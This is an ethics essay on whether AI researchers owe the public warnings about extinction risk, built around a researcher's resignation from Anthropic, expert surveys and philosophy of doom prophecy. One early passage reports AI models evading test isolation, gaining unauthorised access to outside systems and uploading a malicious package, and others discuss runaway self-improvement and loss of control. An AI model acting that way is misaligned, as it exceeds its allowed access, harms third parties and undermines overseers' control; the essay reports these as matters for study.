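# Do AI Researchers Have a Duty to Warn the Public About Risks They Do Not Expect to Prevent?

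## Researchers who warn without expecting to prevent

Since 2023, some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have warned the public that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Most add that they cannot prevent this by themselves. Whether they have an ethical duty to warn depends partly on what they expect to happen and what they think a warning could change.

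The warnings are mostly about frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which train the most capable AI models. Roughly, researchers at these companies fear that some company will build a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, before anyone knows how to align it. Aligning an AI system means making it reliably pursue what its developers and users intend.

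### What they are afraid of

Developers shape an AI model's behaviour by training it, looking at what it does, and training it some more, rather than by writing it line by line like ordinary software. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that these methods can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but cannot robustly align them. He wrote that the plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AIs good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align current AIs.

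Models from two AI companies showed the problem that summer. During internal tests in July, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking exercises that were connected to the internet by mistake. Gonzales (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* that in one case the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. When Anthropic replayed the exercise and told the model unambiguously that the internet was real, it mostly stopped. These incidents were far from attempts to seize power, but the worry is that a system far more capable than its supervisors could be just as reckless.

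Such a system might arrive through recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces better AI, each improvement speeds up the research, and at some point people can no longer follow or contain the process. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists this as the nightmare scenario, alongside more familiar dangers such as people using AI to design biological weapons.

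Competition also gives each company a reason to continue, whatever its staff believe, because a company that stops on its own hands the lead to a rival that may care less about safety. Marks gives roughly this explanation for why developers carry on, citing commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers. American companies have a similar worry about Chinese ones. A single researcher can easily feel powerless, since the race goes on without anyone who drops out.

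### A resignation and two replies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

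The Indian outlet Mathrubhumi reprinted the thread. Coxon claimed that the people who make AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior figures who tone this down for the press privately admit they are afraid. Comparing his two employers, he said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but trusted no one else to act responsibly and so felt they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office chat program). He ended by asking researchers still inside the companies whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway".

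Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. This time the audience was larger, with more than 100 million views in a couple of days.

Coxon's warning is narrower in his interviews than in the thread. He told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not think it was cutting corners on safety at the moment. These remarks are consistent with the thread if the race itself is irresponsible, which seems to be his view. The Wall Street Journal, in a passage Queally quotes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal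 Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’*, reported that he believes no company can responsibly develop AI that outperforms people across a range of tasks unless governments intervene or the industry slows down together.

He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. This somewhat weakens the charge that such warnings are meant to promote the stock, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline, which is debatable because he said he had seen no safety compromised. Another Fortune (2026) article criticized posts like his for leaving the public unsure what to do next.

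Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes a later post in which he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was happening faster than Anthropic had thought. The 10% is his own estimate, not a company forecast, and there is no record of similar events to check it against.

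Marks, writing in a personal capacity, also backed Coxon. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something about as bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He added that many staff desperately want to slow down. He stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make those outcomes less likely. So Coxon, Hubinger and Marks agree on most of the facts, but only Coxon concluded that he had to leave.

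### How much of the field agrees

Hubinger's number is less unusual than the reaction to it implied, but the evidence on what AI researchers in general believe is old and messy. The extinction estimates still in circulation in late 2026 come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in top AI venues, reported by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asked some of them how probable it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed the 1,321 answers to this version of the question. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

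A mean three times the median indicates that a minority gave very high numbers. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Hubinger is still more worried than most respondents, because his 10% covers a single decade and the question Kauk analysed had no deadline.

Some researchers reject the survey itself. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of roughly 20,000 people invited to take it. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If people who dismiss the risk of extinction are also more likely to decline, the results will lean towards alarm.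 Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias, but the opinions of people who never answered are hard to measure.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in June and July 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. The most common answer was malicious use, at about 11%. Only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The survey also found that 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater.

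O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology and not as a potential superintelligence. The question can't support so strong a conclusion, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation as their biggest worry. But the result is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that the whole field is privately terrified. It is weaker evidence about Coxon's claim, which concerned people inside the frontier companies, because 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

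The newest figures are for smaller disasters. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected three rounds of anonymous estimates from 272 AI experts, who could read each other's reasons and revise, for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. For 18 of 24 kinds of risk, the panel put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% if organisations and governments took no new precautions. The average was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill in deception or weapons design. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10% even with what the study calls pragmatic mitigations. Catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad enough cyberattack might cause such losses without threatening anyone's survival, so these figures can't be used as probabilities of extinction.

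Some researchers who think the danger is overstated put the risk at effectively zero because they do not believe the field is on the path to superintelligence, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a poll of 475 members of Dietterich's association in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas. AI agents have since solved famous century-old mathematical problems, so that view is now harder to hold with confidence, though skill at mathematics doesn't establish that self-improvement will run away. People who warn have also been wrong about dates before. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers a former OpenAI engineer who was certain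 in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was only months off.

Ignorance may explain some of the disagreement. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that capable AIs with very different goals would still share certain intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. The experts who worried least were also the least familiar with such concepts. Their lack of worry could also explain their unfamiliarity, since people who find a risk implausible have little reason to read about it.

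### What the people who warn expect

Other researchers spoke out before and after Coxon. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whom the press calls the "godfather of AI", left Google in 2023 and began speaking publicly about existential risk. He has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction. Mrinank Sharma, head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter saying "the world is in peril". He did not say why he was leaving, beyond remarking on how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions. Anthropic told CNN that he had not been in charge of its broader safeguards. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June 2026 after several years of alignment research. NDTV reported that when Coxon's thread appeared, Turner confirmed that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone, and said, "It was literally my day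 job to think about how to stop that."

Bilal Chughtai, another safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned soon after Coxon. He wrote that AI could kill us all, that time to avoid this might be running out, and that capabilities were improving much faster than anyone's understanding of alignment. He added, "I am optimistic that navigating AI safely is possible," but only if the companies coordinate to avoid a "manic race", according to the Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*.

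Almost none of these people are completely hopeless. Sharma's letter is bleak but contains no specific forecast about AI. Hinton estimates that survival is far more likely than extinction. The bluntest prediction came from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned. He expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if we build it without more robust alignment, so his prediction depends heavily on whether alignment improves first.

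Coxon thinks people could avoid the disaster but doubts that they will do what it takes. He called himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies on the pace of AI development more feasible. But he did not feel that we were on track to prevent a global race, and he said that preventing one might require a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

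None of these researchers thinks one person can prevent the risks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slower pace days before Chughtai resigned, and the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind endorsed the call. If these executives need everyone else to slow down with them, a researcher posting on X can hardly expect to slow development alone.

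Expecting a warning to fail is different from expecting the disaster. A researcher who puts the probability of extinction at 10% does not expect extinction, but she may well expect her warning to leave that probability unchanged. That is futility, the expectation that an act will not achieve its aim. She can think her own warning is futile and still think that governments and companies could avert the disaster, or even that they probably will.

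Few of those who have spoken up seem to have thought that doing so was completely futile, perhaps because people who think so mostly keep quiet. International Business Times reports that Coxon at first meant only to leave, then decided that his resignation could be useful. His last appeal was to colleagues who keep working because they believe it is all happening anyway. If one of them is right, and the companies will press on, governments will act too late, and one more voice will change nothing, does she still owe the public a warning?

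## What a public warning is and how it differs from a prediction

If warning people always meant trying to get them to prevent something, a researcher who thought prevention hopeless could hardly give a sincere warning, let alone have a duty to give one. So it matters whether telling people about a danger is enough to count as warning them.

In this report, a public warning is a statement to the general public that a serious danger exists, made so that people know about the danger or act on it. The speaker need not work for the organisation creating the danger, though inside experience gives people a reason to listen. The danger must threaten the audience or others they care about.

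### Telling people and getting them to act

In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, the philosopher John Searle borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he takes. The two lists end up identical. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can correct his list. But if the shopper took pork chops by mistake when his list said bacon, changing the list won't fix the mistake. Statements, including predictions, are like the detective's list because they are supposed to match the world, while requests are like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to match them.

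In English, one can warn people that the ice is thin or warn them to keep off it. Searle thinks "warn" adds the idea of something bad to whatever the speaker is mainly doing, and that statements need not be attempts to affect anyone. In his earlier book *Speech Acts* (1969), he likened warning to advising rather than requesting. J. L. Austin, whose classification Searle was revising, had listed warning with ordering and pleading, among acts that favour or oppose a course of action. Searle objected that Austin had no consistent principle for sorting speech acts. *Threats, Warnings, and Assertions* mostly agrees with Searle, arguing that unconditional warnings generally assert something, while conditional ones combine several speech acts.

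Searle seems right about this. Someone who shouts to his neighbour that the river is rising has warned him, even if he knows the neighbour is too stubborn to leave. A researcher who expects nobody to act can therefore warn the public sincerely, as long as she believes the danger is real. Fortune complains that posts like Coxon's leave people unsure what to do. That may be a fair criticism of how useful the posts are, but a warning doesn't have to include instructions.

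### Whistleblowing and other neighbours

Whistleblowing requires more than telling people about a danger. *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas, 2015) sets out Peter Jubb's six-element definition, in which someone with privileged access to an organisation's information intentionally discloses wrongdoing that others are deliberately concealing. The disclosure targets an organisation, goes to an outside body that could correct the wrong, and becomes public. *Theories of whistleblowing* (Ceva and Bocchiola, 2019) describes whistleblowing more simply as a member of an organisation exposing corruption, fraud or general abuses of power within it.

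Axios and many of Coxon's supporters and critics called him a whistleblower. According to the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label because he did not reveal company secrets and was only saying in public what AI researchers discuss privately.

He meets some of the conditions for whistleblowing. He had inside access and he accused his employers, and the philosopher Sissela Bok defines whistleblowing as dissent that includes an accusation. But the race was not a secret. Fortune noted that more senior people had already warned about it. He also did not allege fraud. The Next Web points out that he never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure it is under.

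The hardest part to classify is Coxon's claim that senior figures privately admit to fears they tone down for the press. If the claim is true, he disclosed information about a danger that some people were keeping from others, which could reasonably be called whistleblowing even though he leaked no documents. But Hubinger said much the same under his own name within a day, so the information can't have been very closely guarded. Most of the thread is a public warning, and Coxon's description of himself is fairly accurate.

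Whether a public warning counts as whistleblowing matters because, under some theories, whistleblowing is a duty only when it is likely to prevent the harm. Jubb's definition of whistleblowing also requires a recipient who could fix the problem, which a public warning does not need.

Coxon also engaged in advocacy, which means asking for something in particular. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he called on other staff to rethink their work. People often warn and advocate at the same time, but an audience can accept one and reject the other. Someone might agree that superintelligence could kill everyone and still oppose a ban on improving AI models.

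A confession is about the speaker's own wrongdoing. Coxon had some grounds for one, since he stayed in pretraining after a friend tried to persuade him to leave, saying it could be dangerous for the world. He could have expressed regret for staying without telling the public anything new about the danger.

Private dissent can have the same content as a public warning, but only colleagues or managers hear it. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for the research organisation METR, wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". This was a public warning, but it would have been private dissent if he had said it only to his old colleagues.

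### Four meanings of "unable to prevent"

A researcher who thinks she can't prevent a catastrophe could mean any of four things:

- *I can't prevent it alone.* This is true of almost everyone, and she can believe it while thinking that the catastrophe is unlikely.
- *My profession can't prevent it.* Even if every AI researcher spoke up, governments or company heads would still have to do something, and they might not.
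- *Nobody will prevent it.* Governments and companies could stop the race, but she predicts that they won't.
- *Nobody could prevent it.* No choice open to anyone would make a difference.

Few people who warn about AI hold the last view. Coxon told the Hindustan Times that he is definitely a "doomer" if the word means someone who thinks we are going to die unless we change what we are doing. The French writer Yves Cochet comes much closer to the last view when he discusses industrial civilisation. *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020) quotes him as saying that its collapse is certain by about 2030 and that people, however powerful, can now alter its course only marginally.

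People easily confuse "nobody will stop it" with "nobody could stop it". A researcher who stays silent because "it's happening anyway" could mean either, and she may never have worked out which. But if companies could slow down and just seem unlikely to, she is partly forecasting their choices, and she may be pessimistic partly because other people are silent too.

Philosophers often hold that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. This would excuse a researcher from preventing a catastrophe she can't prevent, but not from warning about it, because she can still publish a warning. If futility cancels a duty to warn, it must be for some other reason, perhaps because the purpose of the duty was prevention.

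The later arguments about small chances of success concern researchers who think "I can't alone" or "nobody will" prevent the risk. For those who think "my profession can't", it matters whether researchers as a group can do more than any one of them. For those who think "nobody could", a separate question is whether people should hear about a danger they can do nothing about.

### The doom prophet's problem

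Someone who predicts extinction is trying to say what will happen, but hopes very much to be wrong. If people listen and avert the danger, the prediction will be false.

The German philosopher Hans Jonas thought this was no reason to hold back. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he wrote, "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". He thought it would be the height of injustice to mock alarmists afterwards because things had not turned out so badly, since "To have been wrong may have been their merit". The Claremont Review of Books interprets him as saying that such predictions have a practical purpose, not a theoretical one. The abstract of Jonas's *The Heuristics of Fear* describes him as hoping to become "a Cassandra in reverse". He wanted people to believe his warnings and so prevent the disasters he predicted, unlike Cassandra in Greek myth,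 whose correct prophecies nobody believed.

Jonas's defence answers the charge that a failed prophecy must have been a mistake, but it leaves the prophet in an awkward position. Dupuy observes in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future* that if the disaster happens, nobody thanks her, and some people may accuse her of causing it. If it doesn't happen, people laugh at her. From the outside, a disaster that people averted looks much like one that was never coming. Every false alarmist can use Jonas's defence too, so it can't show that any particular warning was justified.

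Günther Anders, another German philosopher and a friend of Jonas, told a version of the story of Noah in which Noah is tired of forecasting a flood that never arrives and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which only someone mourning a child or wife may wear, and goes into the city. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He tells them that many have, and that they are the dead, which amuses them. They ask when this happened, and he answers, "Tomorrow." The day after tomorrow, he explains, the flood will already have happened and nobody will be left to mourn, so he has come to mourn them in advance. Then he goes home, takes off the sackcloth and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter knocks and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false", and a roofer soon comes with the same offer.

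Noah talks about the flood as a fact, but the parable depends on the carpenter hearing it as something he can still act on. Someone else in the crowd might have gone home to spend a last evening with his family, which would be sensible if the flood really were inevitable. A letter in Inference objects that the strategy is too idealistic even when the message gets through because, as Anders himself knew, changing people's consciences does not guarantee that the world changes.

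### Treating the catastrophe as fated

Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher who draws on both Jonas and Anders, thinks the main obstacle is disbelief, not ignorance. In *Rational Choice before the Apocalypse*, he cites Henri Bergson's memory that before August 1914 war had seemed "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". Dupuy blames the way we usually picture time, as a tree whose branches are all merely possible until we reach one. A catastrophe on one branch doesn't feel real, so people who know about it still don't quite believe in it.

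Dupuy proposes that we picture the future as fixed and look back at the present from there, which he calls "projected time". Because people react to forecasts, a forecaster who wants to be right has to find a future that will still come about after everyone has heard the forecast and responded. Dupuy calls this a fixed point. French economic planners once tried to find a desirable one, a picture of the future attractive enough for people to want and credible enough for them to act on, so that their actions would make it real.

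Bad news works differently, because if people believe a catastrophe is fixed and then prevent it, the future was not fixed. Dupuy addresses this by adding the words "barring an accident", so that the forecast is that people will avoid the catastrophe except for a small probability, ε, that they fail. He claims that deterrence works with probability 1 − ε precisely because there is a probability ε that it won't, since if ε were zero, the future would contain nothing to fear.

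Dupuy's main example is nuclear deterrence. *MAD Thinking* (Bryar, 2024) explains the paradox that deterrence has to work perfectly, but if it does, the threat loses its credibility and stops deterring. There were dozens of close calls during the Cold War, and former US defence secretary Robert McNamara concluded that we had been lucky. Dupuy suggests that the close calls may also have protected us by keeping the fear of nuclear war alive.

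It is not clear that any of this needs a new theory of time. An ordinary branching tree of possible futures can include a small chance of catastrophe that frightens people into being careful. Dupuy says he means something different, because in projected time the catastrophe and its absence are not alternatives but are superposed, somewhat like states in quantum mechanics. But the earlier essay gives the accident a probability, while the 2020 essay holds that this kind of indeterminacy cannot have one. He also wants the weight on catastrophe to be as small as possible, and a researcher who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, or 50%, can't honestly mention it as a possible accident in an otherwise happy forecast.

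People might also give up. In his 2020 essay, Dupuy argues that announcing a collapse as certain discourages people from acting, just as blithe optimism does. He complains that others credit him with the "absurd" idea that holding a catastrophe to be certain gives us the best chance of avoiding it. His own view distinguishes a future that is certain from one that is necessary but still indeterminate. That is a lot to expect someone to grasp from a post on X. Even people who understood it would still have to coordinate. Two companies that believe in the same catastrophe each need some reason to trust the other to slow down.

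### What conditional forecasts resolve

Dupuy accepts that ordinary warnings pose no logical problem. His example is Bison Futé, the French service that forecasts holiday traffic. It describes how bad the roads would be if drivers kept to their plans, so that some will change them. If they do and the roads are clear, the forecast was not wrong, because it was conditional on drivers keeping to their plans.

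Invented numbers show how this works for AI. Suppose that catastrophe has a probability of 0.5 if the race continues and 0.1 if companies slow down. Suppose also that the probability of slowing down is 0.02 if everyone who is worried stays silent and 0.05 if many of them warn the public. The overall risk is then:

- with silence, 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.492
- with warnings, 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.480

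In this example, the warnings raise the chance that the race slows down from 2% to 5%, which cuts the risk of catastrophe by 1.2 percentage points. If the catastrophe is extinction, that reduction would save a huge number of lives in expectation. The people who give the warnings still expect, with probability 0.95, that the race will continue, but they have good grounds for thinking that the warnings help. They also need not expect a catastrophe, since even an unchecked race ends well half the time.

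The puzzle about self-defeating prophecy mostly goes away. If warnings lead to a slowdown and nothing terrible happens, it can still be true that the risk would have been 0.5 otherwise. The overall figure of 0.480 still holds after publication, because it already allows for the effect of the warnings. It is a fixed point in Dupuy's sense, and accepting it requires no unusual view of time.

Some of the difficulty remains when the public is very responsive. If publishing a frightening overall figure made a slowdown almost certain, the real risk would fall towards 0.1 and the published figure would be far too high. If the forecaster published 0.1 instead, people might relax and carry on racing. But researchers who expect nobody to listen hardly have this problem, because they expect publishing a forecast to change the risk very little.

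The probabilities in a conditional forecast are hard to check. If companies slow down, nobody finds out what would have happened had they kept racing. If they don't, a single outcome can't show whether the risk was 0.5 or 0.2. Conditional forecasts make a warning consistent, but people still have to judge it by the reasons behind it.

The four meanings of being unable to prevent something differ in what they imply for the same numbers. "I can't alone" means that one more warning barely changes the 0.02 chance of slowing down. "My profession can't" means that the chance stays at 0.02 even if every researcher speaks. "Nobody will" means that the chance is close to zero, whatever the reason. "Nobody could" means that the risk would still be 0.5 even with a slowdown.

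### Giving both figures

Someone who warns honestly should therefore state both the conditional risk and the overall risk, and should not present a conditional danger as settled. The conditional figure leaves out how likely she thinks the race is to continue, and people can't tell from the overall figure alone how much a change of course would help.

Public warnings about AI rarely include both an overall estimate of the risk and a conditional one. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within the next decade, which Newport quotes, is an overall estimate, so readers can't tell how far it would fall if companies slowed down. Coxon's remark about being a doomer is conditional but has no number. Saeri and colleagues did better by having a panel of experts estimate risks both with and without further precautions, though an overall figure would also require the probability that those precautions are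 taken.

Jonas might have allowed more licence. He argued for a "heuristics of fear", under which we should give prophecies of doom more weight than hopeful ones when the stakes are high enough. He also wondered whether averting ecological disaster might require a "dangerous game of mass deception", like Plato's noble lie. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reads these remarks as a warning, meant to scare people into changing voluntarily before they had no choice. Dinneen also cites Marianna Gensabella Furnari's objection that a noble lie is self-contradictory, because it coerces people into a responsibility that should come from their freedom.

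A researcher who calls extinction inevitable when she puts it at 48% asks people to trust her expertise while telling them something she doesn't believe. Exaggeration may sometimes get more attention, though how audiences respond to it is an empirical question. Karl Jaspers, whom Dupuy quotes approvingly, thought that people who are certain of war help to bring it about, while those certain of peace grow careless and drift into war. Someone with the numbers above can avoid both mistakes by saying: "If the race continues, I think there's about a 50% chance of catastrophe. Slowing down would cut that to about 10%. I don't expect us to slow down, so my overall estimate is 48%."

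## Where a duty to warn could come from

A researcher may honestly say all this without having a duty to say it. She might have such a duty for at least four reasons: she could do some good by warning, she helped create the danger, her profession requires it, or she knows something the public has no other way to learn. Only the first clearly depends on whether the warning might work.

### Being able to help

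Anyone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning in it ought to wade in, even at the cost of muddy clothes. From this example the philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, drew a general principle, which he used to argue that people in rich countries must give far more to famine relief. Among the things people had failed to do for refugees from East Bengal, he listed writing to their parliamentary representatives and demonstrating in the streets, so speaking up can count as aid too. Applied to AI, the argument goes:

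1. If people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, they ought to do so.
2. Human extinction would be very bad.
3. A researcher can help to prevent it by warning the public.
4. She can do this without giving up anything morally significant.
5. So she ought to warn the public.

Singer also held the stronger principle that people must help unless they would have to sacrifice something comparably important. This makes premise 4 much easier to defend, since losing a job is not comparable to extinction. But many philosophers think there is a limit to how much a person can be obliged to sacrifice.

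A researcher who expects to fail will reject premise 3. The child in the pond will almost certainly live if someone wades in, whereas a post on X may change nothing. Singer's principle covers what is "in our power to prevent", and on a strict reading one person's warning never qualifies. But he also writes of an obligation to "mitigate or prevent" an evil, and on that looser reading, making catastrophe slightly less likely might be enough. On either reading, a researcher certain that her warning would do no good has no duty of this kind.

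A researcher can't excuse her silence just because thousands of colleagues are equally able to speak. Singer thinks it absurd that a bystander should owe a drowning child less because other bystanders are also doing nothing. He does accept that people can owe less when others have already given, because they need only supply what is still missing. Similarly, a researcher may have less of a duty to warn than the hundreds who spoke before her, if her warning would add little.

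This argument applies to everyone, including people who have never worked on AI. It is strongest for people the public will believe, so a retired pioneer like Hinton may have more of a duty than an unknown engineer. It can also support silence, because Singer accepts that we ought to prevent as much suffering as we can, and a safety researcher might prevent more by keeping a job she would lose if she spoke out.

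### Having helped to create the danger

A plumber who realises that he has cracked a gas pipe owes the residents a warning, even if he suspects that they will ignore it. A passer-by who smells gas should probably warn them too, but the plumber has an extra reason. The corresponding argument about AI is:

1. Someone who has helped to create a serious danger ought to warn the people exposed to it, if they can't easily discover it themselves.
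2. Some AI researchers have helped to create a serious danger.
3. The public can't easily discover how serious it is.
4. So those researchers ought to warn the public.

California law contains a version of premise 1. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the majority of the Supreme Court of California described an earlier case in which the state had placed a teenager with "homicidal tendencies" in a woman's home without telling her about them. He attacked her, and the court held that those who create a foreseeable peril must warn people who can't readily discover it. The ruling also quotes the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, which says that people who realise only after acting that they have created an unreasonable risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to stop it from taking effect. That rule would fit an AI pioneer who came to fear the technology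 late in a long career.

Hinton himself raised the obvious objection to premise 2. *Should AI Development Be Stopped?* (Silk, 2023) recounts him telling The New York Times in 2023 that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". He was probably right, but being replaceable affects how much difference someone made, not whether they took part. A getaway driver is still complicit in a robbery even if the gang could have found another driver. Michael Davis's complicity theory of whistleblowing relies on a similar thought, since it derives the duty to speak from one's own part in a wrong.

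The objection that the danger doesn't exist yet is harder to answer. Coxon says current models can't cause extinction, so he has helped to create at most a step towards a system that other people may or may not build. Chip designers, investors and paying customers have also contributed. If every contribution created a duty to warn, much of the population would have one.

If contributing to a risk creates a duty to warn, the duty probably varies with how large and direct the contribution was and how easily the person could have foreseen where it led. A pretraining researcher at a frontier company would then have a strong duty, because the job is to make models more capable. Safety researchers are difficult to place because their work may have reduced the danger but may also have helped companies sell more powerful models. An academic's contribution depends on whether the companies built on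 her published methods.

### What the profession requires

Doctors have duties that their neighbours lack, because they have taken on a role in which other people rely on them. Something similar might be true of AI researchers:

1. People who take on a profession ought to follow its reasonable ethical standards.
2. The standards of computing require professionals to disclose serious dangers to the public.
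3. AI researchers are computing professionals.
4. So they ought to disclose serious dangers to the public.

Two large professional societies have codes that could support a duty to warn. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) asks computing professionals to report "any signs of system risks" that could cause harm. If managers ignore the problem, professionals may have to "blow the whistle". But ACM adds that "capricious or misguided reporting of risks can itself be harmful", so professionals should first assess the situation carefully. Members of IEEE, the engineering society, promise "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment".

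The IEEE wording is blunter than the ACM code's, since it names no recipient and doesn't tell members to try their managers first. The ACM code mostly directs reports to "appropriate parties" and mentions whistleblowing for cases where leaders fail to act. It also allows professionals to disclose confidential material only to "appropriate authorities", and only when the material is evidence of a violation of the law, of organisational regulations or of the code itself. A researcher who posted secret test results on X would have trouble justifying the post under that rule.

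Coxon's kind of warning revealed no company secrets, so it fits better under a separate ACM principle about sharing technical knowledge with the public, including the limitations and vulnerabilities of computer systems. IEEE also asks its members to improve society's understanding of intelligent systems. Neither code limits these duties to cases where a warning would succeed, though the ACM says the purpose of whistleblowing is to reduce potential harm.

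The ACM code's main requirement might be caution in deployment rather than warning. It calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. When nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code requires frequent reassessment as the system evolves in use; otherwise, the system should not be deployed. Someone who warns that her company can't control a system, and then helps release it, may be following one part of the code while breaking another.

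One objection to Premise 1 is that these codes bind only people who accept them. The ACM says its code should guide all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way", but it requires a commitment only from its own members. AI researchers don't need a licence or have to join a professional body. Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the group that wrote the 2018 code, said the ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version, but "It didn't happen a lot", according to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018). He said the ACM now aims to talk to people about their decisions.

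Weak enforcement doesn't cancel a promise, so members still have a duty. For everyone else, the codes are only evidence of what computing professionals think they can reasonably expect of each other. That evidence counts for something, but a researcher who never joined can fairly ask why a society's rules should determine what she owes the public.

### Knowing what the public can't find out

The last argument is the simplest:

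1. Someone who knows about a serious danger to other people ought to tell them, if they can't learn about it in any other way.
2. Some AI researchers know such things about AI.
3. So they ought to tell the public.

Premise 2 is plausible for staff of frontier companies. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most of the information outsiders get about developers' practices is what developers disclose, either voluntarily or because a rule requires it. Staff may have seen test results or plans that were never made public. They also hear the private fears that, by Coxon's account, senior colleagues tone down for the press. An academic outside the companies has neither kind of information, though she may be much better than the public at interpreting what the companies publish.

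But members of the public who were determined to find out what insiders feared could have learned most of this well before September 2026. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune calls his post nearly identical to Coxon's and reports that it had 6.1 million views, compared with roughly a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours.

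This shows that premise 2 is false of the general alarm, at least if "can't learn" means that the information isn't available anywhere. One could reasonably weaken premise 1 to cover dangers that people could learn about but haven't, since most people don't follow the resignations of AI researchers. Even then, the duty shrinks as the news spreads. Once Hubinger and Marks had confirmed Coxon's account under their own names, the next employee to repeat it was telling people little that was new. An employee who knew of an alarming test result that her company had kept secret would have a much stronger duty to warn, though she would also have to consider her confidentiality obligations.

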